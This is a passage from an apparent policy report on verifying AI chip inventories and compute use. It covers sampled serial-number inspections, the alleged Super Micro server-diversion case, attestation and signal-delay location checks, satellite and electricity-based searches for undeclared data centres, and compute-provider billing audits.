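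The formula also assumes that the verifier draws chips independently from the whole list. H100s commonly sit eight to a server, and smugglers are likely to take whole servers. If 1% of the servers are gone, reading all 304 serial numbers in 38 randomly chosen servers has only a 32% chance of revealing a missing one. Inspectors would be much more likely to detect the loss by checking one chip in each of 299 servers.

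The required sample also depends on how well inspectors can recognise a fake. If they miss half of the fakes they examine, a 1% share of fakes is as hard to find as a 0.5% share would be for a perfect inspector, and the sample doubles to about 600. If the fakes pass every time, no sample is large enough. A verifier with limited hours may therefore learn more from testing 300 chips thoroughly than from glancing at the labels on 3,000.

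The verifier has to draw the sample. An operator that chose the 300 chips could choose 300 genuine ones, and the verifier would learn nothing about the other 99,700. The same problem arises if the operator learns the selection early enough to prepare for it. The operator should therefore submit its final list before the verifier draws the sample, and the verifier should reveal the selected serial numbers only on site, a few racks at a time. If an operator fears that the verifier will use the draw as an excuse to look at sensitive equipment, each side can contribute a secret random number, and the two numbers combined can determine the sample, so that neither side controls it.

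### At the site

When the inspectors arrive, they check the identity of the people who meet them against the names they received in advance. They then go to the chosen racks, read the serial numbers and compare them with both the declaration and the operator's equipment database. If anything doesn't match, the inspectors should find out why before they leave, even though the operator may simply have been careless.

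A sample from the list can reveal chips that the operator declared but doesn't have. To look for chips that the operator has but didn't declare, the inspectors have to pick racks at random, read the numbers on the chips and check them against the list. A verifier enforcing a ceiling on the fleet needs this second sample more than the first, because an operator trying to stay under the ceiling gains nothing by declaring chips that don't exist.

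Avellar and Grunewald note that an inspector who knows only roughly how many chips should be at a site can still learn a lot from seeing that the building could never house them. That finding would justify an investigation even without any serial numbers.

The inspectors leave with photographs of the equipment, marked with the time and location, and screenshots of the matching inventory records. This evidence allows someone who wasn't there to review their work and the next team to see what has changed. In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the inspectors or BIS then write a report that lists the serial numbers they verified, any discrepancies, the operator's explanations and recommendations for further review. The report goes into a central database, where BIS can consult it before renewing a licence.

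All of this gives a reliable result only if the equipment in the racks is what it appears to be.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun with conspiring to divert servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Liaw had co-founded the server builder Super Micro, Chang was a sales manager in its Taiwan office, and Sun was a contractor. Prosecutors valued the technology at about $2.5 billion, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

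The alleged scheme relied on a company in Southeast Asia that bought the servers and was supposed to store them. According to prosecutors, after the real servers had left for China, the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of physical replicas to satisfy two kinds of inspection (Fortune, 2026).

The first audits were the manufacturer's own. The indictment, as reported by KEYT, says Sun photographed and filmed the staged servers for one auditor, who was elsewhere "enjoying entertainment" that the buyer had paid for. The manufacturer's compliance staff had become suspicious as the orders grew, put shipments on hold and started audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds and weaken the reviews, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

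In December 2025, the Commerce Department sent an officer to check on the servers. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly moved labels and serial-number stickers onto replicas, which they repacked in the manufacturer's boxes. The indictment says Sun also made false statements to the officer. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

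Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to defraud the United States. The judge is due to sentence him in September 2027, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*, which also reports that Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). The accusations against Liaw and Chang remain unproven. Super Micro is not a defendant and says it is cooperating with the investigation.

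If the account in the indictment is accurate, even checking every serial number in the warehouse would not have shown the officer that the servers were fake, because the numbers were genuine. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should look for signs of tampering on labels, check the credentials of everyone they meet, and test whether the equipment works.

A powered-on chip can also prove its identity cryptographically, through a process called attestation. Recent AI chips each contain a unique secret key. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A replica has no valid key, and replaying an earlier answer doesn't work because the number is new each time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number first and then using attestation for confirmation,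 because attestation takes more time.

Attestation is awkward for chips in storage, where the defendants allegedly kept the replicas. An inspector would have to choose boxes at random and have staff unpack the servers and connect them to power. This is slow, but a buyer keeping thousands of expensive servers in boxes for months is unusual enough to justify the extra effort. The verifier could also set a deadline for installing the chips and treat a missed deadline as a reason to visit.

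### Checks without a visit

Inspectors can't be everywhere, so Avellar and Grunewald also consider four ways to check on chips from a distance and rate how effective each one is. A "high" rating means the method is hard to evade for any of three kinds of adversary: well-resourced groups with links to a state, companies that buy through intermediaries, and firms set up to broker illegal sales. "Medium" means a sophisticated adversary could evade it, and "low" means a moderately resourced one could. The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement and did not test the methods. The frequencies in this table are rough estimates based on the work each check involves.

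| Method | What it proves | How often | Effectiveness | Access it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site visit | The sampled chips are present and, if inspectors run them, genuine | A few times a year at risky sites | High | Invasive |
| Fixed cameras | Nobody has visibly moved equipment out of view | Continuously | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup only |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Equipment that matches the list was in front of the camera | Monthly or more often | Medium | Relatively invasive |
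| Random request to send in a chip | The chip was close enough to arrive by the deadline | On any day, for a few chips | High | Relatively invasive |
| Signal delay | A device with the chip's key is within a certain distance of a known server | Daily or more often | High | Not invasive |

Fixed cameras have long been used in arms control. The IAEA watches nuclear material with cameras in tamper-evident housings, and UN inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras to monitor missile-engine test stands. The main weakness of cameras in a data centre is that the operator could replace the video feed with a false one, and AI has made convincing video much easier to produce.

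Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving each camera a cryptographic key that identifies it as the source of its footage, and keeping it in view of at least one other camera so that nobody can tamper with it unseen. They also suggest laser scanners, which the nuclear inspectors use too, to detect movement across a boundary around the racks independently of the cameras. The equipment may be hard to get, because the IAEA's cameras aren't on general sale and the researchers could not confirm that the most suitable commercial camera they found records its location and the time in its footage.

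In a video walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the building while a remote auditor says where to go. The auditor might ask the employee to open a particular server or hold up a code the auditor has just supplied, which makes it difficult to substitute a recording. This is far better than letting the operator send its own film, as Sun allegedly did. But even a genuine live video can show a fake server, so the auditor also needs to see the selected machines running and ask for attestation from their chips, which works as well over a network as in person.

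Instead of visiting, the verifier can issue a return request, picking serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby collection point, such as a US embassy. A chip that arrives on time was probably in the country when the request went out. Staff at the collection point must examine it as carefully as an inspector would, because the owner might send a replica or a different chip with the right number on it. Collection points would need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few countries with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

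Return requests are easy to spread over a year. If 1% of a fleet has disappeared, making 25 random requests a month gives a 22% chance of detecting the loss in any given month and a 95% chance over the year. A single visit to check 300 chips has the same 95% chance, but might happen eleven months after the chips disappeared. The burden on the operator would be fairly small. At the replacement rate in the supercomputing study, a data centre with 100,000 chips already removes more than 37 faulty ones a month, and BIS could lend it substitutes while its own chips were in the post. An operator with only a few hundred chips, all in use, would find the requests more disruptive.

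### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location checks based on signal delay work because no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km through fibre there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, and a reply over that distance would take at least 38 milliseconds, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in Shanghai.

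A slow reply is much less informative, because the chip might be far away, the network might be busy or the route might be indirect. The verifier therefore needs servers close to the data centres, especially near the borders of countries where the chips aren't allowed. A radius of 1,000 km around Singapore covers parts of several countries, so a single server wouldn't show which of them a chip was in. Replies to several servers can narrow the area.

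Developers have built a rudimentary version for H100 chips, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on the technology. Avellar and Grunewald consider the method cheap compared with chipmakers' profits. It lets a verifier check an entire fleet instead of a sample, but chips must be running and connected to a network, so it doesn't work while they are in transit or in a warehouse. It could not have located the boxed servers in the Super Micro case, although a buyer whose chips never came online would have attracted attention.

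The "high" rating for effectiveness is hard to accept without qualification. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that an adversary might manipulate the network or take control of one of the trusted servers. Another weakness is that the measurement locates whatever device holds the chip's secret key, and MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper warns that current chip security isn't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting that key. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Signal delay may well be highly effective against a commercial smuggler, but a rival state would probably want inspectors to examine the chips for tampering before it relied on their replies.

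### What US rules and Nvidia require

US rules already require some operators to report regularly on their chips. Under BIS's data-centre validated end user programme, an approved operator can receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, it must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring other owners of exported chips to keep inventory records too, because inspectors may currently have only shipping records to compare with what they find.

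Two reports a year are enough to keep a list reasonably current, but the next report comes an average of three months after a loss. The operator may not admit the loss even then, so BIS still has to check the report against the chips in the racks.

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would direct the Commerce Department to require exported AI chips to have some means of verifying their location, using techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. Signal delay would be one way to comply, though the bill doesn't prescribe it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, and the Senate's annual defence bill includes a companion version, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted the Chip Security Act.

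Nvidia has moved towards a similar requirement on its own. It had earlier opposed proposals to put tracking devices in its hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. In December 2025 it introduced software that could locate its chips, but as a service for customers who wanted to track their own fleets, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking & Smuggling* (2025). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make this software, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory outside the United States for "neoclouds", which are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

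An operator installs Fleet Intelligence on its servers, and the software sends data about the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The operator can use the results to show BIS which chips it has and roughly where they are. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software supports attestation on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The evidence about older chips is therefore weaker.

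Nvidia says that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as the single example cluster contains. It hasn't said how many chips the new requirement applies to, so nobody outside the company can calculate the share the software covers, as Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out. It also hasn't given a start date or explained how it would determine a chip's location during an audit. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalty for companies that fail to comply.

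The same statement says that Nvidia will "continue" to inspect customers' sites after delivery, so these physical checks are not new. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had put a customer, Megaspeed, on a no-sale list after someone blocked some of Nvidia's shipment inspections. He said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but that both Nvidia and the Justice Department were still investigating. A manufacturer can refuse to sell more chips to a company that turns its inspectors away, but it can't force the company to let them see the chips it has already bought.

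Trading Center also describes a hypothetical case that even perfect location data would not reveal. An operator rents a server to an approved customer and later gives someone else remote access to it. The server does not move, so the serial number, the rack map and the signal delay remain correct, but the verifier no longer knows who is using the chips.

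## Searching for undeclared data centres

A verifier can test a chip's signature or ask for its return only if it knows the chip exists. To find an undeclared data centre, it has to look for the things every data centre needs: a building with cooling and power equipment, a large supply of electricity, chips that somebody made and sold, and people to run it. Most of the public evidence on how well this works comes from researchers using commercial satellite images and company filings. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but they don't publish their success rates.

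### What shows from above

Chips turn almost all of their electricity into heat, and a large data centre has to get rid of that heat outdoors. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, compiles a public database of AI data centres, and its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories. The first is cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, beside the building or on its roof. The second is a row of backup generators, mostly diesel, along the walls. The third is a nearby substation that connects the site to the grid.

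The power lines leading to the substation are visible too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal by Aaron Scher and colleagues, notes that even public satellite images show the lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need comparable amounts of power. A large power line may therefore supply one of these plants rather than a data centre.

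Drones and aircraft can photograph a site from the side and in much finer detail than satellites can. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell whether a data centre is running. But a rival state can close its airspace to drones, whereas satellites can photograph its territory without permission.

### From fans to chips

Epoch AI's researchers begin with tips from news reports, company announcements, social media posts and older databases, and often find more sites while investigating them. After the New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings on it because they had already identified a similar Amazon site in Indiana.

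Next, they estimate how much heat the site can remove. In images with a resolution of about 30 cm, they can usually identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and fans. A statistical model they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products converts these into a cooling capacity. For example, a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model estimates the towers' capacity at 210.5 MW, and the water flow listed in a permit works out at about 212 MW.

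Two formulas then lead to the number of chips:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × hardware overhead)

IT power is the maximum power the computers can draw. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, and the hardware overhead accounts for power used by the network and the other parts of the servers. If the cooling equipment implies 100 MW of IT power and each chip is rated at 1,000 watts, the site can support about 57,000 chips. This assumes a hardware overhead of 1.74, which the researchers derive from a recent Nvidia server.

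The researchers often don't know which chips are inside, so they infer the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. A wrong guess could easily distort the compute estimate more than miscounting a fan would, because chips differ in how much computing power they provide per megawatt. According to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, has 824 MW of IT power and about a million H100-equivalents, or 1,240 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia using Huawei's own chips has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, or about 480 per megawatt.

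Finally, the researchers compare their estimate with any documents they can find. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application states how many there are and how powerful they are. At Abilene, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 MW per building, and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

Epoch AI says that 80% of its estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the 100 MW site, that means between 41,000 and 80,000 chips. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of it. However, they had adjusted the model using those same figures, so it may do worse on a new site. They once calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for its size, because they had mistaken one type of cooling equipment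 for another. A verifier can use a method this rough to find an undeclared data centre and estimate its approximate size, but not to determine whether a declared one is 500 chips short.

By late November 2026, the database covered 96 data centres with 15.1 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimated that these held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The range is wide because both the capacity of the sites and the world total are estimates.

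The missing half isn't necessarily hidden, since the researchers prioritise large sites that opened in 2024 or later and mostly cover sites in the United States. They also acknowledge that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold significant compute. But a search that begins with news and company announcements will work best for finding sites whose owners want attention, and an undeclared site would produce far fewer tips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that the published method focuses on the energy calculations and doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes the first steps harder for another team to repeat.

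### How small a site can analysts find?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*. They conclude that analysts can still find most data centres as small as about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, data centres quickly become difficult to tell from ordinary buildings.

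| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | How common similar equipment is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers of any size: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of the rest |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, which look like long boxes | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, with 19% of the floor space |
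| 100 | 0.1 MW | Outdoor units like those of ordinary air conditioning | Packaged units: 43% of buildings, with 58% of the floor space |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. The chips fit into about 2,000 m², but companies normally install 10 MW of cooling on buildings many times that size. At a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chillers look like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. Only 3% of the almost six million commercial buildings in the United States have such chillers, but analysts would still have well over 100,000 buildings to examine. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container.

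Koopmanschap and Barten cite only one test of these limits. It used a classifier, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025, that tells data centres from other buildings. The classifier identified every sampled site above 10 MW and missed every site below, but there were only four of these, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. A classifier that could recognise half of all such sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. No site was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test doesn't show where in that range detection begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites Clymer tested. If there were 20, a classifier that misses one in seven could still have identified them all. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that their limit rests on a single analysis, and that a more determined search might find smaller sites.

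Searching a whole country also produces false alarms. Suppose analysts run a classifier over 100,000 large buildings, of which 100 are data centres, and it wrongly flags 1% of the others. Their list would contain about 1,000 ordinary buildings along with the 100 data centres, and they would need other evidence to tell the two apart.

The limit also depends on power rather than compute, so a site just small enough to escape notice will hold more compute as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips deliver about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. At that rate, a 10 MW site could hold about 40,000 H100-equivalents after three years. Verifiers may also need to look for smaller amounts of compute as developers learn to train models more efficiently.

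### Electricity records

A verifier with access to an electricity company's records could narrow the list by searching for customers whose consumption is high and fairly flat. Data centres show this pattern because they run day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less power at night. The verifier would learn only a site's total load, which is much less informative than measuring the power of individual workloads inside.

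A utility can easily notice a 10 MW load, but many ordinary sites have one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which was probably too low even then. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. On average, each could draw 75 MW, about as much as 58,000 H100s. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large university campuses also use a lot of power around the clock.

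The number of similar sites grows quickly at lower loads. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, there are between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres above 1 MW, and a verifier would also have to rule out hospitals, hotels and refrigerated warehouses. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, but millions of mid-sized businesses might use that much power, so a verifier can learn very little from the load alone.

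Electricity records are most useful when combined with overhead images. Records can show an unusual load in a building that looks ordinary, and images can distinguish a data centre from a smelter with the same load. A cryptocurrency mine is harder to rule out because it also contains many computers that give off heat. If doubts remain, inspectors could make a short-notice visit.

The verifier needs the utility's cooperation, which a domestic regulator can require but a rival state can't. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that governments could share electricity data more readily than most intelligence because it is less sensitive. Utility records leave out power a site generates for itself, so Scher and Thiergart suggest watching off-grid power plants as well.

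### Working back from production

A verifier can also use the number of existing chips to estimate how much compute could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's worldwide total of 20.2 million. They call these chips, but the unit is H100-equivalents. This is clear from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which puts Google's holdings at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the world's total.

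Epoch AI attributed 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to particular companies, 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group, and 3.36 million to everyone else. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace much of this remainder too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

With a bound of a million H100-equivalents, the production figures alone would allow for a secret data centre almost as large as the largest known one. That is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has a computing capacity of 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The better evidence against a secret site that size is that it would need hundreds of megawatts of power and cooling, which someone would probably have noticed. But the same million could be spread across 100 sites of 10,000 each, and satellite images offer much less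 assurance about those.

The remainder is also too uncertain to measure hidden compute, and it includes smaller companies with ordinary uses for their chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the institute corrected an error that had inflated the "Other" category by about 1 million H100-equivalents, as much as Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of all the unaccounted chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the underlying sales estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. An error of only 10% in the total would be 2 million H100-equivalents.

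Many chips are also in transit or waiting for installation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but that, assuming a three-month delay, only 16 million were running. A verifier that compared sales with chips in data centres would therefore have found a gap of about 4 million even if everyone was honest.

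A verifier can know who owns the chips without knowing where they are. If Google owns 5 million H100-equivalents and declares 4.8 million, the other 200,000 are hidden from the verifier. Koopmanschap and Barten's bound therefore holds only if the known owners declare everything, and rival states in a treaty can't assume that they will. To check this, the verifier would have to add up the capacity at each owner's declared sites and compare it with what the owner had bought.

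Both sets of figures have changed since then. Koopmanschap and Barten reported that Epoch AI had located the sites of only 15% of the world's chips; Epoch AI's estimate in December 2026 was 46%. But the ownership figures go only to the end of 2025, and the stock is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Broadcom shipped Google TPU chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of the earlier world total.

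### People, payments and customs records

Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would protect whistleblowers, and four would use informants or interviews with staff. Scher and Thiergart think verifiers could be using such human sources within a year. An employee can say what the chips are for, which is an advantage over images.

Whistleblowing works best at large sites because more people know about them. If each person who knew about a violation had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, a project with 500 people would have a 99% chance of exposure, but one with 20 people only an 18% chance. Real people don't decide independently, and a government may choose staff who are loyal or afraid, but large projects would still be more likely to be exposed than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise expect smaller sites to leave fewer traces of every kind.

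Large data centres are also expensive. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so a 10 MW site would cost about $380 million and a 100 MW site about $3.8 billion. A listed company would struggle to leave this much spending out of its accounts, although it might not say what the money bought.

Epoch AI's estimates of chip ownership show how such records can expose a wrong figure. According to the *Methodology* for its chip-owner data, analysts put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 11% in 2024. If the share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than before. This seemed unlikely while Meta was rapidly expanding its AI business, so Epoch AI raised the 2025 estimate to about 13%. A regulator with access to invoices could do the same calculation far more precisely. A government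 agency that publishes no accounts would be much harder to check, and only two of the eight proposals include financial intelligence.

Customs records can show which country the chips went to. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database from November 2026 that combines customs and production data to estimate how chips are distributed worldwide. If a country had received 500,000 H100-equivalents and its declared sites held 350,000, the verifier could ask about the other 150,000. Smuggled chips wouldn't appear correctly in these records, but inspectors could look for discrepancies in sellers' files. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that international inspectors check small samples of sales data rather than demand complete records, which companies might refuse to hand over.

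### What repeated images add

Repeated images are well suited to catching construction because it is slow. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the sites in Epoch AI's database take between just over one year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. A verifier that looked once a month would have at least a dozen chances to notice even the fastest project. Monthly site visits, by contrast, could easily miss a 29-day training run.

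A series of images also makes each image easier to interpret. A finished building may look like a warehouse, but earlier images could show workers installing generators and chillers. The verifier could also reserve expensive images for places that have changed since it last looked. Epoch AI takes a similar approach, using free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, which are frequent but blurry, to detect land clearing and new roofs, and buying sharper ones to identify the cooling equipment.

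Satellite monitoring would therefore be well suited to checking a promise to stop building data centres or limit their size. The researchers have already recorded one stoppage, when Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025.

Observing a data centre from outside is much less useful once the building is complete, because the owner can replace the chips with little visible change. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site's power will rise from 237 to 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, while its computing capacity rises from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst who watched only the cooling equipment would see growth of about two-thirds while compute more than quadrupled.

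Images reveal even less about what the chips are doing. Epoch AI notes that a data centre's average power draw is typically 60% to 80% of its capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Thermal images may show that a site is busy, but the heat looks the same whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. It may also be unclear who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives only a wide range for Google DeepMind, which probably used between 1 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products.

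### Sites that someone is trying to hide

All of these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten believe a verifier can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. This is their judgement rather than a measured probability. They describe active concealment as under-investigated, and intelligence agencies may have methods that public research doesn't cover.

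A site at the top of that range would match the example cluster and could finish the same run in 29 days, while one at the bottom would need about 290 days. A verifier could therefore confirm every declared chip and still be unable to rule out a prohibited run of that size elsewhere.

Tracking new chips from the factory would make the search easier. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if tracking were complete, the verifier would have to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began, because no new chips could reach secret sites afterwards. That search would still have to account for millions of chips sold before tracking started. Without complete tracking, the verifier would have to keep searching for as long as the agreement lasted.

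## Reports from compute providers and developers

Satellite images and sales records can help a verifier find a data centre but rarely show who is using it. If the chips are rented, the company that owns them knows who its customers are and how much each one uses, because it has to bill them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments use this knowledge to check on AI developers, much as they use banks to look for money laundering. They call these companies compute providers, a term that also covers firms such as Meta that mainly supply chips to their own staff.

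### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed staff at six of them. They found that providers already collect most of the information needed for a basic compute check.

| Type of record | Examples | Already collected? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
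| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Cluster | Power consumption, network traffic between machines | Yes | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| Individual machines | How busy each chip and its memory are | By some providers | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| Content | The customer's code and data | No | – |

Compute providers promise not to look at customers' data unless they have permission, need to do so to keep the cluster working or are legally compelled. This limits what they can report. A provider can't tell which data a customer trained on, how the model is built or whether the customer tested it for dangerous capabilities. Power and traffic patterns give some idea of whether chips are training a model or serving users, but bills don't show this directly. The provider also can't see what the customer does in anyone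 else's data centre.

### Who the customer is

A bill is of little use to a verifier if it names a shell company. Heim and colleagues think compute providers could establish who their largest customers really are, as banks must under "know your customer" checks. Very few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model, so a provider could check each one thoroughly, using intelligence reports on the owners if necessary.

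Avellar and Grunewald describe similar checks for chip exporters. The exporter would collect the buyer's registration number, the names of its owners and directors, and the chips' location and intended use. It would then check the names against the US government's lists of restricted companies and sign a statement that it had found no unresolved warning signs. Accredited auditors could review this work, and BIS could compare the statements with licences and shipping records to find large buyers nobody had checked.

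Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of both the checks and the audits as medium. One weakness is that the commercial databases exporters use may be incomplete and miss a buyer's real owners. They give a low rating to a simpler test, which checks whether the declared use fits the customer's line of business. It might flag a biology laboratory that suddenly needed a lot of compute, but a buyer could set up a front company with a more suitable business.

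### Adding up one customer's quarter

A provider that knows its customers can calculate how much compute each of them used. Avellar and Grunewald call this a compute provisioning audit. The provider gathers each customer's bills and the matching allocation logs, which show what chips the customer had and when. It uses these and an estimate of utilisation to calculate the FLOP for each job. It then adds up the customer's jobs and checks the total against the chip-hours (one chip rented for one hour) on the bill.

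Suppose a developer rents 30,000 H100s for a 90-day quarter. Its bill covers 30,000 × 90 × 24 = 64.8 million chip-hours, which would be 2.33 × 10^26 FLOP if the chips ran at peak speed throughout. The total is 7.0 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 1.17 × 10^26 FLOP at 50%. The same bill is therefore consistent with totals above or below 10^26 FLOP, depending on whether utilisation exceeds about 43%.

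The allocation logs add some detail:

| Record | Chips | Days | Chip-hours (millions) | At 30% (10^25 FLOP) | At 50% (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 24,000 | 60 | 34.56 | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| Job B | 6,000 | 60 | 8.64 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Job C | 20,000 | 30 | 14.40 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Logged as idle or under repair | 7,000 | 30 | 5.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Billed, but missing from the logs | 3,000 | 30 | 2.16 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
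| Total | | | 64.80 | 6.5 | 10.8 |

The logs cover all but 2.16 million chip-hours. The gap could be a billing error, a lost log or a job that nobody recorded. At 40% utilisation, those chip-hours could have provided about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is only 3% of 10^26, but more than Google used to train PaLM in 2022.

Heim and colleagues point out that the total for a customer is also an upper limit for any single job. The logs lower that limit. Job A alone would have needed 80% utilisation to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the provider can be fairly confident that it didn't. But if all three jobs were stages of one training run, together they would have reached 10^26 FLOP at 48% utilisation. The provider would have to find out what the jobs were for before it could rule this out. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the exact utilisation hardly matters, because job A passes it at anything above 8%.

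A provider that can measure utilisation doesn't have to assume it. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they have carried out, and the provider can also estimate utilisation from memory traffic or power use. Heim and colleagues warn that power use doesn't rise in proportion to the work done, so estimates based on it are more reliable when calibrated for each type of chip. The peak speed can also be uncertain, because an H100 does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A provider should therefore report chip-hours as well as FLOP, so the verifier can redo the calculation with different assumptions.

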